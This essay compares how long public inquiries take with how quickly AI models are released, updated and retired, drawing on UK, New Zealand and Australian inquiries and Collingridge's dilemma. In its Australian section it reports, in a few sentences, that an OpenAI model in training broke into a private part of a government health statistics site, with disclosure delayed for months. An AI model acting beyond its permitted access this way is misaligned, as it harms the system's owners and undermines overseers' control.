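# Can Public Inquiries Keep Pace with AI Models That Change Every Few Months?

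## What is a public inquiry, and what would keeping pace mean?

Boris Johnson, then the UK prime minister, announced a public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic in May 2021. In *Public inquiries*, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) expected no final report before 2027. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its published schedule retires the original version on 11 December 2026. An inquiry announced on the day of GPT-5's release that took as long as the Covid-19 one would deliver its final report in 2031 at the earliest.

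A public inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up, but does not run, into a matter of public concern. In the United Kingdom a minister picks the chair, usually a serving or retired judge, and sets the terms of reference, the written instructions on what the inquiry must examine and often when it must report. The chair then runs the inquiry, though ministers can still remove the chair or end the inquiry early. No minister has ever done either, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, a guide from a London think tank. Past subjects include transport accidents, fires, deaths in custody and the decisions that took Britain to war. Jason Beer, a barrister and the leading British authority on inquiries, summarises the job as finding out what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to stop it happening again.

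### Who can investigate, and with what powers

Most British inquiries are now statutory, meaning that a minister sets them up under the Inquiries Act 2005 and the chair can compel people to testify and hand over documents. A non-statutory inquiry has no such powers and depends on cooperation, but it can be quick. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004 took eight months, and McKee and colleagues rank it among the most effective that Britain has held. Paul Scully, then a business minister, wanted a non-statutory inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software because it would be faster. Faults in the software had led to the wrongful prosecution of people running local branches. The government later had to convert that inquiry into a statutory one, which itself took time.

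An inquiry into an AI company would face the same choice, but the choice would matter more because most of the evidence (test results, internal messages, logs of what a model told its users) is held by a private firm. A bill before Parliament, known as the Hillsborough Law, would oblige public bodies and officials to assist even non-statutory inquiries, with possible criminal sanctions if they do not. As the Institute for Government points out, the duty does not extend to anyone else, so an AI developer could still refuse to assist a non-statutory inquiry. Even with statutory powers, a British chair cannot readily enforce a demand against a company or an executive outside the country, and many of the leading developers are American.

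Several other bodies do similar work. The table takes each from a country where it is common.

| Kind of inquiry | Who sets it up | What it can compel | Whom the findings address | Must anyone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory public inquiry (UK) | A minister | Witnesses and documents | The minister, and any organisation that the chair names | No |
| Non-statutory public inquiry (UK) | Usually a minister | Nothing | The minister, and any organisation that the chair names | No |
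| Royal commission (Australia) | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Witnesses and documents, on pain of criminal penalties | The Governor-General; in practice, the government | No |
| Parliamentary committee inquiry (UK) | The committee itself | Witnesses and documents, with weak sanctions | Usually the government, which by custom replies within two months | No |
| Congressional investigation (US) | A committee of the House or Senate | Witnesses and documents, by subpoena | Congress and the public | No, unless Congress passes a law |
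| Inquest (England and Wales) | A coroner, whom the law requires to investigate certain deaths | Witnesses and documents | The court, and anyone with the power to prevent further deaths | They must reply, but need not act |
| Regulator's study (UK, US, Australia) | The regulator, sometimes at a minister's direction | Information from companies | The government, the public and the regulator itself | Not at first, though enforcement may follow |

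Legislative committees can start an inquiry when they like, without waiting for a minister to find a chair and settle terms of reference, which is a large advantage. Their power to make witnesses appear varies. A House of Commons committee has little practical means of punishing someone who refuses. In the United States, Congress can refer a refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution, and two former advisers to Donald Trump each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House committee.

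An inquest has a narrower scope than a royal commission: it usually concerns one death and settles only who died, when, where and how. But a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths can write directly to a company, which must then say within 56 days what it will do or why it will do nothing. A parliamentary committee that addresses its recommendations to the government puts no such duty on an AI developer.

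Regulators come closest to being able to act on what they find, while the other bodies in the table have to persuade someone else to act. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business without accusing them of anything, and can bring a separate case later if the answers warrant one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can follow a market study with a fuller investigation and then impose binding orders.

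### What changes when a model changes

ChatGPT runs on a model, the trained system that produces the answers, and its developer, OpenAI, replaces the model from time to time while the product keeps its name. A model version is one fixed release of a model. Developers often identify versions by date because one public name can cover more than one version. OpenAI's list includes a GPT-4o from August 2024 and another from November 2024, and *Model deprecations*, a page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June and October 2024. If a witness told an inquiry "I was using GPT-4o", the inquiry would still not know which version gave the answer.

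In everyday use, a release is the arrival of a new named model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to 9 July 2026. An update changes a model without giving it a new name. The release interval is the time between one model version and the developer's next.

Users often have no say in the switch to a new model. When GPT-5 came out, it replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and the requests that Apple's Siri assistant passes to ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 too, according to the technology news site 9to5Mac. Apple developed neither model, but it had built one into its own service, so its customers got the replacement.

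The product around the model changes too. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra. The next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users became able to connect their iCloud mail and calendars to ChatGPT. In August the company had revised the document that sets out how it intends its models to behave, adding detail on how they should relate to teenagers. Because the model, its features and the developer's instructions can each change separately, an investigator who wants to know why a chatbot did something in a given week needs a record of all three from that time.

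Retirement is the date after which a developer no longer serves a model version to users. It usually comes in stages. Anthropic first marks a model as deprecated, which means it still works but has an end date, and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. These dates apply mainly to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Cloud companies that resell the models may keep different dates.

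Retired models do not always disappear. Claude Opus 3 reached its retirement date in January 2026, but Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers, without promising to do the same for every model. Models are usually available for less time, and Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* tells users to expect deprecation about a year after release.

### Too early to know, too late to change

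The best-known account of why oversight comes at the wrong time dates from 1980, when David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, published *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the harms are hard to foresee because a new technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built it into their social and economic lives.

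Collingridge offered remedies for the dilemma, although later writers tend to quote the problem and skip them. Genus and Stirling list several. Society can keep more than one technical option open, so that it never depends wholly on a single design, and it can prefer many small units to a few very large ones. It can also favour "corrigible" technologies, where people can find a mistake and undo it without too much harm or expense.

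AI models fit the first half of the dilemma better than the second, because a developer that replaces its model every few months can clearly change it. The software that businesses have built on a particular model, the habits of its users, and the company's own way of testing and launching are probably harder to change. Long notice periods exist because customers need time to move. Collingridge's formula also leaves out the possibility that, when the harm becomes apparent, the version that caused it may be gone, and somebody has to work out whether its successor has the same fault.

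The "pacing problem" is the complaint that legal institutions fall behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays by lawyers, engineers and ethicists who thought this was happening for two reasons. One is that lawmakers write rules as if circumstances will not change. Andrew Askland's introduction gives the example of privacy law, where "regulations often address a snapshot of a technology" that has already moved on. Similarly, the US Congress tied states' air pollution duties to the ozone standard of the day, in the same statute that told the regulator to keep revising that standard. The other reason is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In 2001, when a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct, it observed that six years had passed since some of the events, and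 that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Askland takes seriously the argument that law should wait, because most new technologies never cause the harm people fear and a premature rule may fix the wrong thing in place. Askland's answer is lock-in, meaning that once other systems have been built around a technology, a better path may be out of reach even when everyone can see it. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Marchant and colleagues were concerned with legislation, regulation and court rulings, none of which an inquiry produces. But an inquiry's report can be a snapshot in the same way, and turning it into law adds further delay.

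### Three tests of keeping pace

A fast inquiry does not necessarily keep pace, and a slow one may. Three tests separate the things that "keeping pace" could mean:

1. The findings are still true on the day of publication.
2. They arrive while the developer can still act on them.
3. Someone acts on them.

A finding is "still true" in this sense if it describes the systems people are using when the report comes out. If a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice in March, that will always be a fact, but the next version may behave differently. This makes a version-specific finding, a conclusion about how one model version behaved, the kind most at risk. A finding that the company cut short its safety testing to meet a launch date, or that nobody read users' complaints, can hold through any number of releases if the company's habits stay the same.

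A report can pass the second test even after the original version has been withdrawn. The developer still has something to fix if the fault has passed to the next model, or if the procedure that let it through is unchanged. The report comes too late if the developer has already dealt with the problem. It may also come too late if people and businesses have come to depend on the product so heavily that the developer could make the change only at great expense.

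Inquiries in general have a poor record on the third test. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which concerns the deaths of babies at an English hospital, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries and found that 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, roughly one in five, had taken effect. Delay does not fully explain this. A 2013 inquest into a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, produced findings that were still true and usable four years later, when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people. A House of Lords report concluded that acting on those findings might have prevented the second disaster. British inquiries also mostly examine failures of the state, whose departments ministers can instruct, and ministers have less direct control over a private developer. If a developer does change its product after a report, the cause may have been a lawsuit or bad press, so the change is weak evidence that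 the report had an effect.

All three tests measure how useful an inquiry is for preventing the next harm, but people also want other things from inquiries. The campaigns behind the Post Office and infected blood inquiries ran for years after the damage, and the victims wanted an honest account, someone to answer for it, and redress. An inquiry can supply only part of that because it cannot decide civil or criminal liability, though its evidence may help a later court case. McKee and colleagues warn that these aims conflict with quick policy change more often than ministers admit, and they commend Australia for distinguishing more clearly between forensic, policy and truth-telling inquiries. The family of someone who died after months of conversation with a chatbot could care a great deal about having an exact record of what that version said, and of what the company knew at the time, even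 if the model had been out of service for years.

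## How long do inquiries take, and how long does a model last?

British inquiries that started after 1990 and have finished took just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government. The Hammond Inquiry into ministers' conduct in the Hinduja affair, a political scandal, took 45 days, while an inquiry into deaths related to hyponatraemia, a dangerous lack of sodium in the blood, took 13 years and three months.

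The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) puts the average much higher, at nearly five years. Both figures can be right because the government counted only statutory inquiries, which have taken about twice as long as non-statutory ones, and only those that had published a final report in the previous five years. The three-year average goes back to the 1990s, and inquiries have grown longer since.

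The average also leaves out unfinished inquiries, which include some of the slowest, such as the undercover policing inquiry that began in 2015. A sample chosen by finishing date includes long inquiries once they end, such as the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire.

The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives a third average in its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018). The 26 inquiries that had begun and ended since 2005 took a mean of 40 months from announcement to final report. Statutory inquiries usually take longer, but among the ten that the office examined more closely, the six statutory inquiries averaged 33 months and the four non-statutory ones almost 40. The Iraq Inquiry, which had no statutory powers and took seven years, accounts for the reversal. Ten inquiries are too few to overturn the general rule, but they fit the Institute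 for Government's view that scope and purpose matter as much as legal form.

Inquiries in New Zealand are faster, averaging 18 months according to Norris in *The Hillsborough Law should be a starting point for reform*. A 2013 law created three types of inquiry with the same legal powers. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiry reform in New Zealand* puts the narrowest type at ten months on average and royal commissions at 20, though a few royal commissions have run for up to seven years. Since even the narrowest type has full powers to compel evidence, those powers cannot be the main thing that slows British inquiries down. New Zealand sets a deadline and a budget at the start, and a chair who wants more time or money has to persuade a minister. A government department finds the office and helps recruit the staff. Inquiries also need official approval to hire independent lawyers.

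Covid-19 allows a closer comparison, since many countries investigated the same event. Denmark's inquiry reported in seven months and an Australian one in 13 months, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Report on the Cost-effectiveness of Scottish Public Inquiries* (2025). The British inquiry will have taken at least five and a half years, but its brief is much wider.

These averages exclude the wait before an inquiry begins. In the National Audit Office's ten cases, between four and nine years passed from the first incident to the announcement of an inquiry, often because an inquest, a police investigation or a court case came first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the shortest of these waits is roughly as long as ChatGPT has existed.

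### Where the time goes

The National Audit Office divided the ten inquiries it examined into stages. On average, 5 per cent of the time went on setting the terms of reference and appointing the chair and staff, 10 per cent on preparing for hearings, 40 per cent on the hearings and 45 per cent on producing the report. In a 40-month inquiry, those stages would take two, four, 16 and 18 months.

Some inquiries spend far longer getting started. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, about a delayed and over-budget transport project, and the Litvinenko Inquiry, about the killing of a Russian exile, each spent a third of its total time reaching the opening session. Ministers announced an inquiry into an English mental health trust in December 2025, and it still had no chair in September 2026. The inquiry into child sexual abuse was on its fourth chair by the end of 2017. Two had stepped down after victims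 objected to their connections, and another had resigned.

Even after a chair is appointed, an inquiry may have no office. Lord Hardie, who led the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, told the Scottish Parliament that the first task was to find one, and that its computer system then did not work. Each new chair tends to start from scratch because an inquiry closes once it has reported, and its staff leave with what they have learned.

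Ministers can add years to an inquiry by setting its terms of reference too broadly. The Covid-19 inquiry's terms contain 37 sub-clauses under one of its two aims, and the chair has split the work into ten modules. Emma Ireton, a legal scholar who studies inquiries, told the Scottish Parliament that a statutory inquiry could report within 12 to 24 months, but only if ministers made its task "much smaller and more focused". The UK Government agreed in 2025 that an indicative deadline may sometimes be appropriate, but added that nobody can accurately predict an inquiry's length before seeing the evidence.

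Disclosure, the handing over of documents, comes next. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, partly because it and the Metropolitan Police disagreed about what information to disclose. Rebecca McKee of the Institute for Government told the Scottish Parliament that public bodies often do not have their papers in order, which can add several months. Getting documents from private firms can be harder still. Lord Hardie's inquiry began without statutory powers and could not make companies hand over evidence, so it had to become a statutory inquiry.

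Hearings take so long partly because chairs choose to hold so many. The inquiries that the National Audit Office examined spent an average of 102 days hearing 200 witnesses, and considered more than 52,000 documents. It also looked at ten parliamentary committee inquiries, none of which took evidence on more than six days. The Grenfell inquiry held public evidence sessions on almost 400 days, while the eight-month Bichard Inquiry held them on 16 days. The Swedish and Dutch Covid-19 inquiries held no public evidence sessions.

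The chair then has to write the report. Under the rules for statutory inquiries, a chair who intends to criticise someone significantly must first send that person a warning letter and allow a reasonable time for a reply. Lawyers call this process Maxwellisation. The chair of the Mid Staffordshire Inquiry, which examined poor care at an English hospital trust, estimated that it added six months. Roger Mullin, a former MP who gave evidence to the Scottish Parliament, put the figure for the Iraq Inquiry at about two years, though that is a rougher estimate. Lord Hardie thought a month or two should be enough for a reply, though one reply was several hundred pages long.

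Some of this delay looks avoidable. A 2016 review for the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that common law does not require a chair to show people criticism of them before publication if they have already had a proper chance to answer it. The practice had spread partly out of caution. The Scottish committee wants chairs to be able to decide whether to send the letters. An AI developer facing serious criticism could afford to contest every paragraph, so this choice could matter a good deal in an AI inquiry.

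Criminal cases can stop an inquiry altogether. Witnesses who might face charges may refuse to testify to avoid incriminating themselves. The Detainee Inquiry, about whether British intelligence agencies were involved in the mistreatment of prisoners abroad, delayed its formal start while the police completed two investigations. When the police announced a third, the inquiry closed. It held no hearings in 41 months and left an interim report based on documents.

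### How long a model version lasts

A model's lifetime is roughly the time between the date in its name and the retirement date that Anthropic or OpenAI publishes. The date in the name is when the developer finalized that version, which can be some days before the public could use it, so the lifetimes below may be slightly too long.

| Model version | Date in its name | Withdrawal | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
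| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 days (13 months) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 days (12 months) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 days (14 months) |
| GPT-5.1, in ChatGPT | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 days (just under 4 months) |
| GPT-5.1, in the API | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 504 days (16½ months) |

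The lifespans of the three Claude models average 396 days, or about 13 months. Some older models lasted longer, including Claude Opus 3 (about 22 months) and Claude Haiku 3 (about 25). The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been in the API for 29 months if OpenAI keeps to its schedule. The 13-month average therefore covers only some recent models from one company, and developers could make model lifespans longer or shorter.

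OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT but left it in the API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so the model has a different lifetime in each service. GPT-4o has three end dates. Most ChatGPT users lost it on 13 February 2026, business and education customers could keep using it in assistants they had configured themselves until 3 April, and it leaves the API on 14 January 2027. An inquiry that asked whether GPT-4o was still in use would have to specify which users it meant.

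For harm to the general public, a model's lifetime in ChatGPT is probably the more relevant one. On 11 March, OpenAI moved ongoing GPT-5.1 conversations to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, so one long conversation could contain answers from two or more versions.

The gap between releases is shorter than a model's lifetime, because developers keep several versions running at once. Anthropic's Opus models from 2026 are an example. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date Opus 5.5 to 22 September, and its *Release notes* date Opus 5 to 24 July. Anthropic has committed not to retire either model for at least a year after launch. It made the same commitment for the three earlier models, and counting back a year from their earliest possible retirement dates gives launch dates of 5 February for Opus 4.6, 16 April for Opus 4.7 and 28 May for Opus 4.8.

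The gaps between the five releases are 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 57.25 days, or just under two months. Opus is only one of Anthropic's lines. If the same method is right for the others, the company released 12 models to the general public between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or one every 25 days on average.

### The two clocks together

The table divides four inquiry lengths by each of these figures. The two shortest are from 2026 AI inquiries, and the other two are close to the British averages.

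| Length of inquiry | Opus releases (days ÷ 57.25) | Claude lifetimes (days ÷ 396) | GPT-5.1's time in ChatGPT (days ÷ 118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 9 months (274 days) | 4.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 years (1,095 days) | 19.1 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| 5 years (1,826 days) | 31.9 | 4.6 | 15.5 |

The top two rows are more reliable than the rest. The release interval comes from less than eight months of one company's history. Projecting it over five years assumes the pace will hold, and nobody knows whether it will. But even if Anthropic slowed to one Opus release every six months, six would still come out during a three-year inquiry.

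The inquiry in the nine-month row takes 0.7 of a model's lifetime, so a model would outlast it only if the model was new when the inquiry opened. But an inquiry usually follows some harm, and a model halfway through a 13-month life has only six and a half months left. If the wait before the announcement came close to the four years or more in the National Audit Office's sample, the version in question would be gone before a minister appointed a chair.

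A single stage of an inquiry can also last longer than the gap between model releases. Warning letters added six months to the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, enough time for about three Opus releases. The mental health inquiry still had no chair after nine months, in which time there could have been nearly five.

A count of releases doesn't show how much the models improved, but one way to measure that is the price of a given level of ability. Claude Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model, came out on 9 June 2026, by the same one-year reckoning. Opus 5 followed 45 days later, and Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Opus 5.5 then cost a fifth less than Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 is at least as able as Opus 5, the list price of near-Fable 5 ability fell by 60 per cent in 105 days.

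The first halving took only slightly longer than the 36-day inquiry, and the whole fall took less than half as long as a nine-month inquiry. The comparison between the models is Anthropic's own, and list prices are not quite the same as the cost of finishing a task. Three and a half months of data cannot support a forecast for three or five years. But an inquiry into who could afford to misuse a model of this ability might need to revise its answer before it reported.

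### When the number of releases misleads

Counting releases can make the change look bigger than it was. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 as more accurate, but said the update was mainly about tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. Some releases are specialised, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It has its own name and release date, but it would make little difference to a finding about ChatGPT's medical advice to patients. New releases also don't always replace older models. All five of the Opus models that Anthropic launched in 2026 were still available in early December, so a finding about Opus 4.6 from February would still describe a model in use.

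The opposite error is harder to spot, because products can change while the version name stays the same. Between 10 January and 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed its GPT-5.2 models in ChatGPT on five dates:

- On 10 January it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings. By mistake, it also reduced the time at a third, called Extended.
- On 22 January it rewrote the instructions that give GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality, to make it more conversational.
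- On 3 February it made another small cut to the standard thinking time.
- On 4 February it restored the Extended setting.
- On 10 February it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time to make it more measured in tone.

All five changes would fit inside a 36-day inquiry, but a count of new version names would include none of them. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less extended thinking than OpenAI intended. An investigator who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking in late January and again in late February might have found a difference with no new version to explain it.

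Such changes can directly affect safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected more problematic content. That October it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, without changing the model's name. Anthropic also alters models already in service. In November 2026 it reported that text from Opus 4.7 and two other existing models now carried a watermark, a hidden signal that marks it as machine-made.

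*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter way to track changes, meant for outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A finding would apply only to a specified version, together with its components, its connections to other software and the setting in which people use it. If the developer deployed an updated version or changed the technology around it, somebody would have to reassess the finding. This rule would catch the changes that a count of names misses, but if applied to every adjustment, it would have required five reassessments of the GPT-5.2 models in 32 days. An inquiry that adopted it would need a way to decide which changes are too small to matter.

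## Have findings gone out of date before they were published or answered?

A report can go out of date because new evidence contradicts it or because its subject has changed. An inquiry into AI faces both risks, unlike one into a collapsed bridge, which faces only the first. The risk continues after publication, since a government may take more than a year to reply. Five reports are now old enough to compare with what happened next, and a 2024 Australian Senate inquiry can be examined recommendation by recommendation.

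### Leveson's page on the internet

David Cameron, then the UK prime minister, announced an inquiry into the press in July 2011, after it emerged that the News of the World had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone. Lord Justice Leveson published *An Inquiry into the Culture, Practices and Ethics of the Press* in November 2012. About one of its nearly 2,000 pages covers why the internet matters to press standards. Leveson called the internet an "ethical vacuum" and thought readers knew it. He argued that they did not expect the same assurance from a blog or a tweet as from a newspaper, so it was fair to hold newspapers to a higher standard.

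Facebook had passed a billion monthly users the month before the Leveson report was published, so the report's view of where people got their news was already doubtful. The inquiry had heard from Google, Facebook and Twitter, but its terms of reference were about the press.

Leveson's findings about newspapers lasted better, though his remedy was never fully put in place. He concluded that the industry's complaints body lacked independence and power, and recommended a new self-regulator with a second body to check it. Ministers created the second body by royal charter. Most national newspapers then joined a regulator, IPSO, that has never applied for the second body's approval, and in 2024 Parliament repealed an unused law meant to push them to join an approved regulator.

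The inquiry was also meant to have a second part, on unlawful conduct at newspapers and their relations with the police. Matt Hancock, then the culture secretary, cancelled it in March 2018, giving as one reason that the media had changed so much since 2011. Leveson disagreed. A minister who doesn't want a question answered can always argue that it is out of date, and could make that argument about AI every few months as the models change.

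### Four AI reviews finished before ChatGPT

Four large official reviews of AI finished before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the first more than four years earlier and the last seven months earlier.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, after about ten months' work. The committee worried that a few large technology companies were gaining control of too much data, and asked the government and the competition authority to look into it. It also called for urgent research on the use of AI to mislead the public, and asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to consider whether the law could settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. These requests still made sense after ChatGPT was released. The competition authority began a review of general-purpose models in May 2023, and the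 Law Commission was still setting out the liability problem in a 2025 discussion paper.

The committee's advice on regulation aged less well. It had mostly considered systems that do one job, such as reading a medical scan, and concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be "inappropriate" at that stage because each sector's regulator could deal with AI in its own field. But a chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation does not belong to any one sector.

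Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, took longer. Its Enquete commission on AI, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, started in 2018 and delivered a report of about 800 pages in autumn 2020. The commission foresaw that AI would affect how people form political opinions, and it wanted employees to have a say when employers bring AI in. A 2021 law made it easier for works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, to call in an expert on AI, but the governing parties had promised in 2018 to strengthen works councils, so the commission can't take much of the credit. The commission divided its work among groups on the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. This had the same weakness as the Lords' advice, because a single model could do work that fell to several of the groups. OpenAI had described one such model, GPT-3, a direct ancestor of the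 model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, when the commission was nearly done.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its *Final Report* in March 2021. Its best advice was to fund chip factories in the United States and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. Congress funded the factories in August 2022. The US government tightened its own export controls that October, and the Dutch and Japanese governments followed in 2023. The commission thought mostly about rivalry between states, and paid much less attention to what would happen when a private company offered a general-purpose chatbot to anyone with an internet connection.

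Parts of the report by the European Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age (AIDA) went out of date after ChatGPT was released. The report, which Parliament adopted in May 2022, called for more investment in Europe, for letting companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, and for matching the strictness of rules to the risk of each use. The AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in 2021 took the same approach to risk. After ChatGPT, lawmakers found that a model with thousands of possible uses did not fit a scheme based mainly on what a system was for. They kept the risk tiers and added separate duties for general-purpose models. Some of what the committee had learned still carried over, because its chair, Dragoş Tudorache, was one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act.

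AIDA finished four years closer to ChatGPT's release than the Lords did, but this did not help much, because it had the same blind spot. In three of the four reviews, the list of harms held up but rested on an assumption that did not, that an AI system has one main purpose. The lists also deserve some suspicion, because a warning that AI may distort public debate is hard to get wrong when it gives no date or mechanism.

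### Australia's 2024 inquiry and the wait for an answer

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings. It was due to report that September, but the Senate moved the date to 26 November so that members could see whether AI affected the US presidential election, as the committee's *Introduction and background* explains. The committee's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations.

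The inquiry was quick, taking eight months. The government tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the report was due, although the Senate expects a reply within three months. During the wait, OpenAI added GPT-5.1 to ChatGPT and later removed it.

The Australian Government (2026) replied by theme and did not say which recommendations it accepted, so the sorting below is based on what ministers said they were doing. "Refused" means the government took a different course, and "open" means it had not decided or had not delivered.

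| | The committee's recommendation | The government's answer, April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI | Existing laws remain the foundation | Refused, then partly revived |
| 2 | Define "high-risk" by principles plus a list of examples | No such law, so no definition | Refused |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on the list | No list | Refused, then partly revived |
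| 4 | More support for Australian AI capability | Grants and a new funding round | Accepted |
| 5 | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | No definition | Refused |
| 6 | Apply work health and safety law to AI | A review is considering it | Open |
| 7 | Consult workers and employers on regulation | Talks with unions and business continue | Accepted |
| 8 | Keep consulting creative workers | Consultation continues | Accepted |
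| 9 | Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material | No copyright exception for AI, but no duty to disclose | Open |
| 10 | Urgently consult on paying creators for AI outputs | Consultation on licensing, no payment scheme | Open |
| 11 | A right to ask how an automated decision was made | Under consideration | Open |
| 12 | A legal framework and a monitoring body for automated government decisions | Framework in development | Open |
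| 13 | A coordinated approach to AI infrastructure | Voluntary principles for data centres | Accepted, then strengthened |

By this count the government accepted four recommendations, refused four and left five open. The four acceptances are weak evidence that the inquiry changed anything. Those recommendations were for money, talks or coordination, including two for the government to "continue" something, and none put a new duty on a company.

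The other refusals all follow from the first. In *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the committee argued for one law for the whole economy because AI moves so fast that Parliament would otherwise have to keep amending many separate laws. It chose principles plus examples because a fixed list would miss new uses. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, speaking for the opposition Coalition, thought such a law should be a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing law could not.

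When the committee reported, its main proposal was close to the government's own policy. In January 2024 ministers had accepted that existing law did not deal adequately with AI's risks, and that September they published options for mandatory "guardrails", or safety duties. More than 300 people and organisations answered the consultation, and industry warned of lost productivity, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The government dropped the proposed guardrails in December 2025. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal".

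None of the 13 recommendations became pointless because AI had changed. The clearest example of a recommendation going out of date is in the committee's interim report of October 2024, which asked for voluntary codes on labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election. Australia voted in May 2025, 11 months before the government replied, so the recommendation lapsed because of the election timetable, not a new model. Another interim recommendation, on political deepfakes, set its deadline at the following election and can still be acted on.

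The government's reply went out of date faster than the report it answered. Ministers offered voluntary principles for data centres in April. In mid-July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used his speech *AI in Australia's interests* to promise a law making large data centres underwrite their own new power supply. He also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the legislation was due in early 2027. A week after the speech, Fraser (2026) listed the government's new AI safety priorities, which included safety at work, privacy law and automated decisions in government, the subjects of recommendations 6, 11 and 12.

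The April reply also stressed that Australia's new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. On 10 November Albanese announced that there would be a regulator, with mandatory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI model in training had broken into a private section of a government health statistics site in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new measures as the government's response to that break-in. They revive part of recommendations 1 and 3, but they cover the developers of the most powerful models, not high-risk uses across the economy. The committee's finding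 of a gap had been correct for two years, but the government acted on it only after the break-in.

The most obviously outdated finding in the episode was also the government's. To show that mass job losses were not under way, ministers cited an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which put only 4 per cent of the workforce in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency did not expect the largest effects for at least a decade. The analysis was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The 4 per cent figure may still be about right, but nobody could know without repeating the analysis with a newer model.

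### A measurement from medicine

Nobody seems to have measured how long inquiry findings last. Medicine has a comparable figure for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials of a treatment and combine their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) checked 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, for the first sign that later evidence called for an update. The signs were a result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing in size by at least half, new information about harm, or a substantial change in how well the treatment seemed to work. The first two counted only for one of the review's main outcomes or for deaths.

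The median review lasted 5.5 years after publication before it needed an update, but 23 per cent needed one within two years and 15 per cent within one. For 7 per cent, signs that an update was needed had already appeared by the day of publication. The team made these judgements without specialists in each field, so it may have counted some reviews as out of date when they were not, and missed others that were.

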